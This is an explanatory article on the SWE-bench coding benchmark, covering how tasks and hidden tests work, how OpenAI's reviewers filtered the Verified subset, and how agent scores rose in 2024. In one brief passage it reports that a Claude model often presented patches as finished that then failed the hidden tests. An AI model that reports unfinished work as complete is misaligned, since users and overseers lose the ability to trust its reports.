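# SWE-bench scores and what they show about progress in automated software engineering

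## What SWE-bench asks and how answers are marked

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, drawn from the histories of real open-source software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in the paper *SWE-bench* (October 2023), with 2,294 tasks from 12 projects written in Python. Earlier coding benchmarks mostly set self-contained exercises with answers a few lines long. A SWE-bench task gives the system an entire program, averaging 438,000 lines, and a complaint from one of its users, so a good part of the work is finding which lines to change.

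When SWE-bench was released, the best model resolved about 2% of its tasks. By December 2024 the highest reported score was 71.7%, though this was on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered subset of 500 tasks. How much of that rise reflects progress in automating software engineering depends on what a system has to do for a task to count as resolved.

### One task from start to finish

Most open-source projects do their work in public on GitHub, a website that hosts code. A project's repository contains its code and a record of every change to it. A user who runs into a bug posts an issue, a written report on the project's page. Someone then prepares a pull request, a proposed set of edits, which the project's maintainers review and merge into the code if they are satisfied. A careful pull request contains the fix and new tests, short programs that run the code and check the result, so that the same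 bug can't come back unnoticed.

A short example appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the post in which the company behind ChatGPT released the filtered subset. It concerns sympy, a Python library for algebra. A sympy function named `kernS` takes a piece of text, such as "(2*x)/(x-1)", and turns it into a formula that the library can work with. A user found that the function crashed on exactly that input. The issue gives three lines of code that reproduce the crash, the line where the program stopped, and the error message. The function had tried to read a variable, `kern`, that on this route through the code had never received a value. A developer fixed the bug and added this line to the project's tests:

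`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The line fails unless the function returns the right fraction.

To turn the episode into a task, the benchmark's makers restore the code to the state the developer's pull request started from. The system under test receives that code and the text of the issue. It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Patches can be tiny. The one printed in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, for a different sympy bug, only adds one type of error to the list that a function already handles.

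The system does not see the developer's own fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, or the hidden tests that decide whether its answer passes. It can write its own tests, but these may check the wrong thing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its model often submitted a patch as finished that then failed the hidden tests. Evaluators also have to keep the system from finding the answer elsewhere, because the repository's history includes the human fix. For its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI deletes everything recorded after the issue and cuts off network access before a run begins.

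A correct patch need not resemble the developer's. For the `kernS` bug, one programmer might give the variable a value earlier in the function and another might restructure the code around it, and either patch is marked correct if the tests pass. The software developers whom OpenAI hired to review tasks gave this one the best rating on both of their questions: the issue makes clear what is wrong, and the test checks the exact case the user reported. Some other tasks have hidden tests that reject correct patches.

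### The two groups of tests

A program marks the answers without human judgement. It restores the old code, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. If the patch is malformed, the program tries to repair it, and if it still won't apply, the task scores zero. Otherwise the program compares the results with two lists, which Jimenez and colleagues drew up in advance by running the same tests with and without the reference patch.

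The fail-to-pass list holds the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, that is the test containing the new line. The pass-to-pass list holds the tests that passed both before and after the fix. To resolve a task, a patch must pass every test on both lists, with no partial credit. A test missing from the output counts as a failure.

Both lists of tests are needed. An empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test because it leaves the old code unchanged, including the bug. The fail-to-pass tests detect little of the damage a patch may do elsewhere. For example, a patch might stop the `kernS` crash by changing how sympy reads text in general, and so make the library misread formulas it used to read correctly.

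Both kinds of failure appeared in the first experiments. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the patches that applied but did not resolve the task, and found that most passed none of the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 60 to 70% broke no other tests either, so they left the test results unchanged. The rest broke tests that had passed before. A smaller number of patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and a benchmark that used only the fail-to-pass tests would have counted them as successes.

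The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The tests therefore give fairly broad evidence that old behaviour survives, but usually only one checks that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the developer's pull request edited, and the marking program does not run the project's other tests.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

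Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench almost entirely with scripts. They looked for projects among the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that widely used software tends to be better maintained and have more tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects in the final benchmark.

The first filter kept only pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed at least one test file. A script found the links to issues by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the developers' notes. The filter left 11,407 candidates.

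For the second filter, the researchers installed the old version of each candidate's project, ran the developer's tests, applied the developer's fix and ran the tests again. They threw out any candidate that would not install or run, and any in which no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the fix introduced, because the issue seldom mentions its name and an outsider could not guess it. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

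This method scales easily because anyone can run the scripts on another project, or on newer pull requests, and get more tasks with little labour. However, no person checked whether each issue held enough information or whether its tests were fair. Verified's human reviewers later tried to fix this.

The filters also shaped what kind of work the benchmark contains. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) argue that keeping only merged changes that come with tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. The task sizes are consistent with this. The median task has a 140-word issue and a reference patch that changes about 15 lines inside one function. A few very large patches raise the average to 32.8 lines, and the largest is 5,888 lines long.

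Some projects supply far more tasks than others. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 and sympy 386, so these two projects account for more than half of the tasks behind any score on the full set. Flask, another web framework, supplies 11.

### The first results

The models of 2023 could not process a whole repository at once, so Jimenez and colleagues added a search step. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranked the project's files by how well their words matched the issue, and the top files went into the model's prompt along with the issue text. The model then wrote its patch in a single attempt, without being able to open other files, run the code or correct its mistakes.

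Claude 2, an Anthropic model, resolved the most tasks, with 45, or 1.96%. Two SWE-Llama models, which the researchers had trained for the job, resolved 0.70%, and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.20%. GPT-4 resolved none, but the researchers could afford to run it on only a random quarter of the tasks.

Part of the trouble was the search step. With prompts of about 13,000 tokens (word fragments), the length at which Claude 2 scored best, the search found at least one of the files that needed editing on just 35% of tasks. On the rest, the prompt contained none of the code that the developer had changed. Longer prompts included more of the right files but lowered the score, to 1.22% at 50,000 tokens, apparently because the models failed to pick out the relevant lines from the extra text.

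To measure the effect of search, the researchers also ran a version that gave the models exactly the files in the reference patch. This "oracle" retrieval is unrealistic, because an engineer starting on a bug does not know which files the fix will change. Claude 2 rose to 4.8% and GPT-4 to 1.74%. Poor search therefore explains some of the low score, but Claude 2 still reached only 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side.

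Some patches failed for clerical reasons before any tests were run. With the search step in place, Claude 2 produced 2,281 patches, and more than half could not be applied to the code. Of the 988 that could, 302 needed the automatic repair first.

Jimenez and colleagues presented these runs as a baseline from the simplest possible approach and invited others to try systems that could act on the code. The 1.96% score is low partly because the models were weaker than later ones and partly because they worked under conditions in which a human programmer would also have struggled. Any comparison with a later score therefore combines the effects of changes in the models and changes in their working conditions.

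### Resolved rate, scaffolds and attempts

The commonly quoted score is the resolved rate, the share of tasks on which the system's patch passes all the hidden tests. Empty patches and patches that won't apply count as failures. Each task is worth about 0.04 percentage points on the full set and 0.2 on Verified.

A model by itself only produces text. To work on a repository, it needs a scaffold, the software that writes its prompts, runs the commands it produces and returns the results to it. Anthropic calls the model and scaffold together an "agent", and points out that SWE-bench measures the agent and that scores for the same model can vary significantly with the scaffold.

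Anthropic deliberately kept its scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet simple, with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In a typical run, the model looked through the repository, wrote a small script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code, ran the script again to check the fix, and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100. Some scaffolds give the model more help. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes one that shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time. If an edit contains a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and prompts the model to try again.

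However many steps it takes, a run of this kind counts as one attempt. Yang and colleagues treat the resolved rate as the same thing as pass@1, the success rate when a system gets one attempt per task. The more general measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts passes. Researchers usually estimate it by making a larger number of attempts, *N*, on each task and counting the successes, *C*:

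$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *N*, all fail. If two of ten attempts at a task succeed, the task contributes 20% to pass@1 and 78% to pass@5.

Allowing more attempts can raise a score greatly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with one scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The model resolved 15.9% of the tasks with a single attempt (pass@1) and 56% when any of 250 attempts could count. The higher figure relies on the hidden tests to pick out the attempt that worked, and someone with a new bug has no such tests. It shows what the model can sometimes produce, while pass@1 is closer to what a user would get. Some systems take a middle approach, making several attempts internally,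 choosing one without access to the hidden tests, and submitting only that.

### The full set and its two subsets

The SWE-bench team created Lite mainly because running thousands of tasks is expensive. It dropped tasks whose reference patch touches more than one file or has more than three separate blocks of edits, and tasks whose issue is under 40 words or contains images or outside links. It then sampled 300 of the remaining tasks. The team said it aimed to preserve the original spread of difficulty, but OpenAI describes Lite as easier than the full set, which seems almost inevitable given those rules.

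| Name | Tasks | Released | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (full set) | 2,294 | October 2023 | Test whether AI systems can resolve real issues in 12 Python projects |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | March 2024 | Make runs cheaper and faster, with more self-contained bug fixes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | August 2024 | Give a more reliable score by leaving out tasks that human reviewers judged unfair |

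## How the Verified subset was chosen and how it differs from the full set

OpenAI had a safety reason for checking SWE-bench. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, OpenAI counts skill at software tasks as one sign that a model could act on its own. A benchmark that understates a model's skill could therefore hide a risk. OpenAI found three faults that made SWE-bench understate it: some hidden tests rejected correct patches, some issues were too vague to act on, and some of the old programs were hard to set up reliably, so tests failed regardless of the patch.

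OpenAI and the benchmark's makers addressed the setup problem by writing new marking software that runs each task in a container, a sealed copy of the environment it needs. The only way to find the other two faults was to read the tasks.

### A task that was nearly impossible to pass

Task 14520 from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has both of those faults. A user noticed that one of the library's functions accepts a `copy` option but ignores it and always uses `False`. The issue is a few lines long, with two links to the code, and ends with the user asking whether they have missed something.

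The scikit-learn developers kept the option without giving it any effect, and made the function warn that the option would be removed. The hidden test checks the exact wording of that warning, including the version in which the option became obsolete (0.22) and the version that would drop it (0.24). The developers settled on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the system under test cannot see. A programmer who read only the complaint might make `copy` work, or might conclude that the behaviour was intended. Making `copy` work is probably the most natural response, but a patch that does so fails the test.

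A hidden test is over-strict if it fails correct patches for lacking a detail the issue never states. Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark with scripts that removed tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the fix. The scripts did not check for tests that require specific sentences, so this task stayed in.

Clear issues can have overly strict tests too. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task that calls for deprecating a feature called `length_is` (marking it for later removal) in favour of another. The task is clear, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact warning message, which most people would word differently.

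### The review

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to screen reviewers. All 93 reviewers were developers with Python experience. They were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each one they worked on. OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and gave each to three reviewers.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to read the issue first, without following its links or reading the discussion below it, and to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code but cannot ask anyone for clarification. Reviewers then read the reference patch and its tests, and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass those tests. They gave one label for the issue and one for the tests, each with a written explanation.

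| Label | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes clear what a solution needs | Accept every correct solution |
| 1 | Leaves gaps, but has a sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions, but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Is vague, so it is unclear what would count as a solution | Reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Is almost impossible to understand without more information | Are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

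The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as an example of label 2 for the issue and label 3 for the tests. Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur et al., 2025) puts the total labour at about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review of a task.

The question about tests mainly concerns whether correct patches could fail them. Reviewers could report the opposite fault, a weak test that lets wrong patches pass, only through label 3 or the general question about other problems.

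OpenAI then removed every task that any of its three reviewers had given a 2 or a 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major problems. It flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague issue and 61.1% for unfair tests, and removed 68.3% in all.

At least 31.1% of the tasks must have had both a vague issue description and unfair tests, because otherwise the total removed would be higher. This overlap is expected, since the tests for an issue with several possible readings are usually written for only one of them. At most 7.2% of the tasks were removed without any reviewer objecting to the tests, so unfair tests were a much more common reason for removal than vagueness alone.

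### What the worst-of-three rule costs

OpenAI calls its filter "likely to be overzealous", and a short calculation shows why. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task with probability *f*, independently of the others. The task survives only if all three reviewers accept it, so the chance of losing it is

$$1-(1-f)^3$$

If *f* is 5%, the review discards 14% of the sound tasks. At 10% it discards 27%, and at 20% nearly half.

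In return, the rule lets few faulty tasks through. If each reviewer misses a real fault 30% of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it 2.7% of the time. In practice, reviewers who read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, so the rule discards fewer sound tasks and lets through more faulty ones than it would if their errors were independent. In 2026, OpenAI reported that Verified still contained faulty tests.

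The reviewers disagreed a great deal. Oliva and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was a little over 0.2 for the issues and 0.41 for the tests, below the 0.67 that the researchers take as the minimum for reliable labels. They then tried the same kind of review themselves, with seven software engineering researchers labelling 840 tasks from a similar collection. Two people labelled each task and the group met weekly to discuss conflicts, but their agreement never reached 0.67 either. Part of the disagreement seems to come from the questions, since experienced developers disagree about how much an issue may leave out.

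*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives an idea of how much the rule matters, because its dataset keeps only the labels on which all three of OpenAI's reviewers agreed. All three found the issue vague in 61 tasks, while by OpenAI's percentages at least one reviewer did in about 650. For unfair tests, the numbers are 321 and about 1,040. The reviewers therefore disagreed about most of the flagged tasks, especially those flagged for vagueness.

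Random error cannot explain all of the flags, however. If every issue had been clear and each reviewer had flagged 15% of them at random, about 39% of the tasks would have had at least one flag, which is close to what OpenAI found. But only about six tasks would have had three flags, and 61 did, so the reviewers were responding to something in the issues, though not consistently.

A task's absence from Verified is therefore weak evidence that the task is faulty. One reviewer's doubts may have excluded it, and reviewers never examined 595 of the 2,294 tasks.

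### The final 500

After the review about 539 tasks remained. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those judged to take more than an hour, and chose the rest at random. This preference for hard tasks made little difference, because only about 39 tasks had to go. A purely random draw would have kept about 42 of the long tasks, and Verified has 45. (OpenAI also labels these 45 as a separate "hard" subset.)

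The review had already removed most of the hard tasks. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the 1,699 tasks and longer for the other 377 or so. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the review, only 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

The likely reason is that tests for a large change can require more specific details. In the dataset of unanimous labels, the reference patch averages 78 lines where all three reviewers found the tests unfair and 14 lines where all three accepted them. It averages 74 lines for vague issues and 26 for clear ones. Filtering for fairness therefore also favored small fixes, even though OpenAI was trying to keep the hard tasks.

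### How the two sets compare

| | Full set | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged to take under an hour | 77.8% (from the 1,699 reviewed) | 91% |
| Average lines changed by the reference patch | 32.8 | 14.3 |
| Average files changed by the reference patch | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| Share of tasks from Django | 37% | Nearly half |
| Share of tasks from 2020 or earlier | 52% | About half |

The average fix in Verified is less than half as long as the average fix in the full set. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives the patch sizes for Verified, and Jimenez and colleagues give those for the full set.

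Reviewers judged that 39% of the tasks in Verified would take under 15 minutes and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks. Tasks with longer estimates also tend to have larger reference patches. Brand and Denain report averages of 5 lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 lines for tasks of one to four hours.

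The time estimates may be too low. They assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code and who finds the solution. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had engineers fix six Verified tasks. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that METR does not say how well the engineers knew the code. Still, "under an hour" is better read as a rough category than as a measured time.

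Verified also draws more heavily on Django, which supplies nearly half of its tasks, compared with 37% of the full set. This may be because Django's reference patches in the full set were the smallest of the 12 projects, averaging 18.5 lines. The five largest projects supply over 80% of Verified's tasks and the five smallest about 8%.

The larger share of Django tasks probably did little to raise scores. In the 2023 experiments that gave models the files to edit, Claude 2 resolved 6.15% of the Django tasks and 4.8% of all tasks. If half of the tasks had come from Django, its overall rate would have risen by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The shift has more effect on what the score measures, since nearly half of it now depends on how well a system works with a single web framework.

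Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of Verified's tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). There is no equivalent count for the full set, but Jimenez and colleagues counted the tags that projects attached to their issues. They found 481 tags for bugs or regressions (things that used to work but broke) and 167 for features, a ratio of about three to one, compared with almost ten to one in Verified. The two counts use different methods, and most tags fell into neither group, so the difference only suggests that the review removed feature requests more often than bug fixes.

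If the selection removed a larger share of feature requests than of bug fixes, it probably made the benchmark easier. *RealSWE* (2026) tested models on tasks drawn from Verified and from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Every model resolved a smaller share of the feature requests than of the bug fixes. The feature requests also needed larger patches, averaging 187 lines compared with 82 for the bug fixes, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the type of work and how much to its size.

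The review changed the mix of task ages very little. About half the tasks in both sets come from 2020 or earlier, and some in Verified are more than a decade old.

### Lite became easier by a different route

Lite also contains mostly short tasks, with fewer than 10% judged to take over an hour, but nobody reviewed its tasks for fairness. Besides the limits on patch size, issue length, images and links, the SWE-bench team's rules exclude tasks that create or delete files and tasks whose tests check error messages. The rule about error messages would remove some tasks with over-strict tests, while the other rules mostly select for small, self-contained changes.

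*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of Agentless, an open-source scaffold, inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10% lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name or an exact piece of text.

Early scores suggest that Lite is easier than the full set. Jimenez and colleagues list results for six models with keyword search, and all six did better on Lite. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% on the full set and 4.33% on Lite, and GPT-4-turbo scored 1.31% and 2.67%. Each gap is only a few tasks out of Lite's 300. By August 2024, the best scores were 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite, though they may come from different systems.

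### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

When OpenAI released Verified, it reported that GPT-4o with Agentless resolved 33.2% of the tasks. The same combination had scored 16% on the full set, which gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks can affect a score.

Part of it comes from the larger share of short tasks. To see how large that part could be, divide the tasks into those under an hour and those over, and assume that GPT-4o solved none of the long ones. If *p* is its success rate on the short tasks of the full set, then

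$$0.778 \times p = 16\%, \qquad p \approx 20.6\%$$

If nothing changed except the share of short tasks, its score on Verified would be

$$0.91 \times 20.6\% \approx 18.7\%$$

The change in mix then explains 2.7 points of the 17.2-point rise. It would explain less if GPT-4o solved any long tasks but still did better on short ones. The calculation treats all tasks under an hour as equally hard, so the change in mix could explain more if Verified also has a larger share of tasks under 15 minutes than the full set.

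The rest of the rise must come mainly from differences between kept and removed tasks of similar length. The same figures give an estimate of how GPT-4o did on the removed tasks. Suppose it would solve 33.2% of all the tasks that pass the review, which make up 31.7% of the total, and a share *r* of the others. For the two groups to average 16%,

$$0.317 \times 33.2\% + 0.683 \times r = 16\%, \qquad r \approx 8\%$$

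GPT-4o solved the kept tasks about four times as often as the removed ones. Length accounts for some of that gap, because more of the removed tasks were long. But if all its successes were on tasks under an hour, it still solved 36.5% of the short tasks that were kept and only about 11% of those that were removed.

The estimate of 8% assumes that the 1,699 reviewed tasks represent the full set, which is reasonable because OpenAI drew them at random, and that the final 500 represent the 539 that passed, which is nearly certain. It also assumes that the two scores came from comparable runs, which is less certain. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, and chance alone could move a score on 500 tasks by about four points either way, which would put *r* anywhere from 6% to 10%. OpenAI also introduced its more reliable marking software along with Verified. If the 16% came from the older software,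 some of the rise may be due to fewer broken installations.

GPT-4o's 8% solve rate on the removed tasks shows that some of them could be solved. As a rough estimate, if each removed task was either impossible or as easy for GPT-4o as the kept ones, about a quarter of them, some 280, were sound. The review would then have discarded about a third of all sound tasks, which in the worst-of-three formula corresponds to each reviewer wrongly flagging 13% of sound tasks. The true number discarded may well be higher, because the removed tasks were longer and GPT-4o would have solved fewer of them even if they were fair.

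OpenAI compared the sets more directly by averaging the results of several scaffolds within each difficulty band. Success rates within the bands were higher on Verified than on the full set, most clearly in the two bands under an hour, which contain most of the tasks. If Verified had scored higher only because it had a larger share of easy tasks, these rates would have stayed the same, as they appear to do between the full set and Lite. OpenAI concludes that the filter removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

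The scores of about 2% and 71.7% should not be subtracted from each other to measure progress, because only the second is from Verified. If the ratio found for GPT-4o still applied, 71.7% on Verified would correspond to about 35% on the full set, though the ratio may well change as systems improve.

### Impossible tasks and ordinary vagueness

The reviewers' instructions weaken the comparison within difficulty bands. When an issue was too ambiguous to solve, reviewers could estimate the time as if someone had already clarified what was wanted. A task that needed a day of questions and then 20 minutes of work could therefore fall in the under-an-hour band. Removing such tasks would raise the success rate within the band, just as removing impossible ones would.

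OpenAI's reading still has strong support. Reviewers objected to the tests in most of the removed tasks, and even a skilled programmer could not work out the exact warning that scikit-learn-14520 requires. Failing such a task is not evidence about a system's ability. Verified is the better measure of whether a system can carry out a clear request.

But Brand and Denain point out that the filter leaves clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, and that most engineers' work is messier. They add that some of the vague issues might have been solvable with more context. This is more plausible because, for most of the issues flagged as vague, at least one of the three reviewers thought there was a sensible way to proceed. An engineer can also ask a colleague what a request means, and the scikit-learn developers themselves arrived at their answer through discussion.

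Later benchmarks have tried to repair such tasks instead of deleting them. SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to the original issue, along with the names the code should use. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this changes the task, because the system works from an edited specification instead of what the user wrote. The additions make the marking fairer and keep some of the larger changes that Verified lost, but the system still never has to notice that a request is ambiguous and ask what the user wants.

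## How scores rose in 2024

For five months after SWE-bench came out, the best published score for a system that had no help finding the right files was Claude 2's 1.96%. In March 2024 the startup Cognition reported a score seven times as high for Devin, a system that plans its own work, edits files and runs code. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. Those tasks were a random quarter of the full set, so the score has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The benchmark's makers released their own scaffold, SWE-agent, the same month, according to the news list on the SWE-bench website. With GPT-4 it resolved 12.47% of the full set, too close to Devin's score to show which system was better.

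By 5 August, different systems held the best scores on the official leaderboard for the full set and for Lite. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Amazon's Q Developer agent at 19.75% on the full set and Aide, a coding assistant that combined several models, at 43% on Lite. *SWE Bench Lite Analysis* (Pani, 2024) had reported 42% for Aide at the start of July.

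A week later the London startup Cosine announced Genie, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on software work. Cosine's *Technical Report* gives its scores as 30.08% on the full set and 50.67% on Lite. Neither score is on the official leaderboard. SWE-bench's maintainers had begun to ask for a full record of how a system reached each answer, and Cosine refused because the records would have revealed its methods. It published Genie's patches instead so that others could score them. Genie's 30.08% appears to be the highest full-set score published in 2024.

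On 13 August OpenAI released Verified and said that it superseded both older sets. Most leading results after that are on Verified. Anthropic reported 49% in October for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against a previous best of 45%. Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, then announced 53% for OpenHands, an open-source agent running the same model. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists leaderboard entries, including 55.4% on 12 December for an agent from the software company EPAM.

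OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December with a score of 71.7%, about 16 points above EPAM's. That figure can't come from one run on all 500 tasks, because 358 successes would give 71.6% and 359 would give 71.8%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks.

| Date | System | Score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | Full set |
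| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | Random quarter of the full set (570 tasks) |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | Full set |
| May 2024 | Amazon Q Developer agent | 13.82% | Full set |
| 3 July 2024 | Aide | 42% | Lite |
| 5 August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 20% | Full set |
| 5 August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 43% | Lite |
| 12 August 2024 | Genie | 30.08% | Full set |
| 12 August 2024 | Genie | 50.67% | Lite |
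| 13 August 2024 | Agentless with GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) with two tools | 49.0% | Verified |
| 29 October 2024 | OpenHands with the same model | 53.0% | Verified |
| 12 December 2024 | EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.4% | Verified |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% | Verified |

Without the last column, the table would seem to show the best score falling from 50.67% to 33.2% overnight in mid-August.

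### Letting the model work on the code

The systems of 2023 answered a single prompt, while agents such as Devin and SWE-agent work in a loop, in which the model chooses each step based on the result of the last. The model no longer depends on a keyword search to pick the right files in advance, and it has a chance to detect its own mistakes.

Cognition describes a scikit-learn issue that suggested adding a particular line of code. Devin copied the line as written, although it used a variable that was not yet defined. Devin then added the test code from the issue, ran the tests, got errors and corrected the line. Under the 2023 conditions, Devin would have submitted its first version.

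Cognition also reports that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, and infers that the chance to iterate helped. This is weak evidence, since Devin may have been slow and Cognition gives no matching figure for the failures. A better test would keep the model the same and change only the scaffold, which the leaderboards make possible for GPT-4.

| Set | GPT-4 with keyword search | GPT-4 with a later scaffold |
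|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1.31% | 12.47% (SWE-agent) |
| Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% (CodeR) |
| Verified | 2.8% | 22.4% (SWE-agent) |

OpenAI highlighted the comparison on Lite, where GPT-4's score rises from 8 of 300 tasks to 85 with CodeR. CodeR assigns separate copies of the model to reproduce the bug, find its cause and edit the code. The two scores are GPT-4's lowest and highest on that leaderboard, so they show how much a scaffold can change a score, not how much it typically does. Still, the score rises at least eightfold on each of the three sets. OpenAI concluded that safety testing has to continue after training ends, because other people may later get far more out of a model than its developer did.

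It is harder to say which part of the loop mattered most. Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the lines that needed editing and the code around them, and it resolved 3.4% of the tasks. SWE-agent later resolved 12.47% without being shown where to edit. The runs may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the gap is nearly fourfold, so knowing where to edit was clearly not enough for GPT-4.

The pattern was different for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024. It resolved 3.79% of issues with keyword search, 9.39% when given the lines to edit, and about 10.5% when Yang and colleagues ran it in SWE-agent. For this model, finding the place to edit could account for most of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because giving the model only a few lines also hides the rest of the file.

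Feedback from tests helped Devin. Cognition let it see and run the final tests on a sample of 100 tasks, and it solved 23% of them. Some of the gain came from debugging against a failing test, and some from details that only the tests contained. In one Django task, the test required an exact error message that Devin could not otherwise have known. Cognition rightly reports this score separately from the others.

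### Fixed pipelines did about as well as free agents

Devin and SWE-agent let the model decide what to do next. Agentless, the scaffold that OpenAI used for its first Verified results, sets the order of work in advance. The model narrows its search from files to functions to lines, then writes several candidate patches. The scaffold tests them and chooses one.

This was enough to resolve about as many tasks as agents that were free to choose each step. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compared three systems on Verified, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands resolved 53.0% of the tasks, Agentless 50.8%, and Anthropic's simple two-tool agent 49.0%. Unlike the 2023 baseline, all three could look through the repository and test their work.

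However, the tasks they solved only partly overlapped. OpenHands and Anthropic's agent both solved 205 tasks. OpenHands solved 60 that Anthropic's agent did not, and Anthropic's agent solved 40 that OpenHands did not. Agentless solved another 30 that neither of them did. Together the three solved 335 tasks, or 67%, using the same underlying model. A method that always picked a correct patch when any of the three had produced one would have scored within five percentage points of o3.

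The difference in score between OpenHands and Anthropic's agent may not reflect a better design. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) compared their instructions and tools and found them almost identical. OpenHands had an extra opening instruction, a different description of the command tool, and a mistake in its prompt that sent the model looking for a folder that did not exist. Of the 100 tasks that only one agent solved, one agent solved 60 and the other 40. If a coin toss had decided each of these tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 18.

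### Stronger models in the same scaffold

By the autumn, most of the visible progress came from new models. Anthropic tested three of its models on Verified using the same scaffold. Claude 3 Opus scored 22%, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33%, and the October version scored 49%, a gain of 27 points over Claude 3 Opus in about seven months. Anthropic noticed that the newest model corrected itself more often and tried several different solutions where older models kept repeating a mistake.

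Agentless allows a similar comparison across companies. *Satori-SWE* (2025) collects these scores on Verified:

| Model in Agentless | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% |
| o1 | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% |

GPT-4o had scored 33.2% with Agentless in August. The rise of about six points to its later score of 38.8% came from further work on the scaffold or from differences between the runs.

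The scaffold also mattered more for some models than for others. GPT-4o scored 23.0% in SWE-agent, where it had to choose its own steps, and did far better in Agentless, which uses a fixed pipeline. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better in OpenHands, where it also chose its own steps, than in Agentless. This suggests that a fixed pipeline compensates for a weaker model's poor planning and that a stronger model needs it less. The year's gains therefore can't be divided neatly between scaffolds and models, because using tools in a loop helps little unless the model can learn from error messages, an ability it can't use if it gets only one prompt.

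AWS's *Reinventing the Amazon Q Developer agent for software development* reports that models had become much better at using large sets of tools, and that Amazon redesigned its agent to take advantage of this. The new version works in a text-only imitation of a programmer's code editor, where it can open and close files, select and replace code, and undo its changes. Extra logic stops it from getting stuck on an unproductive path.

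EPAM's agent improved even faster, from 39.6% at the end of October to 55.4% six weeks later. Both entries list Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a version number or date, so the second may have used a newer version of the model as well as a better scaffold.

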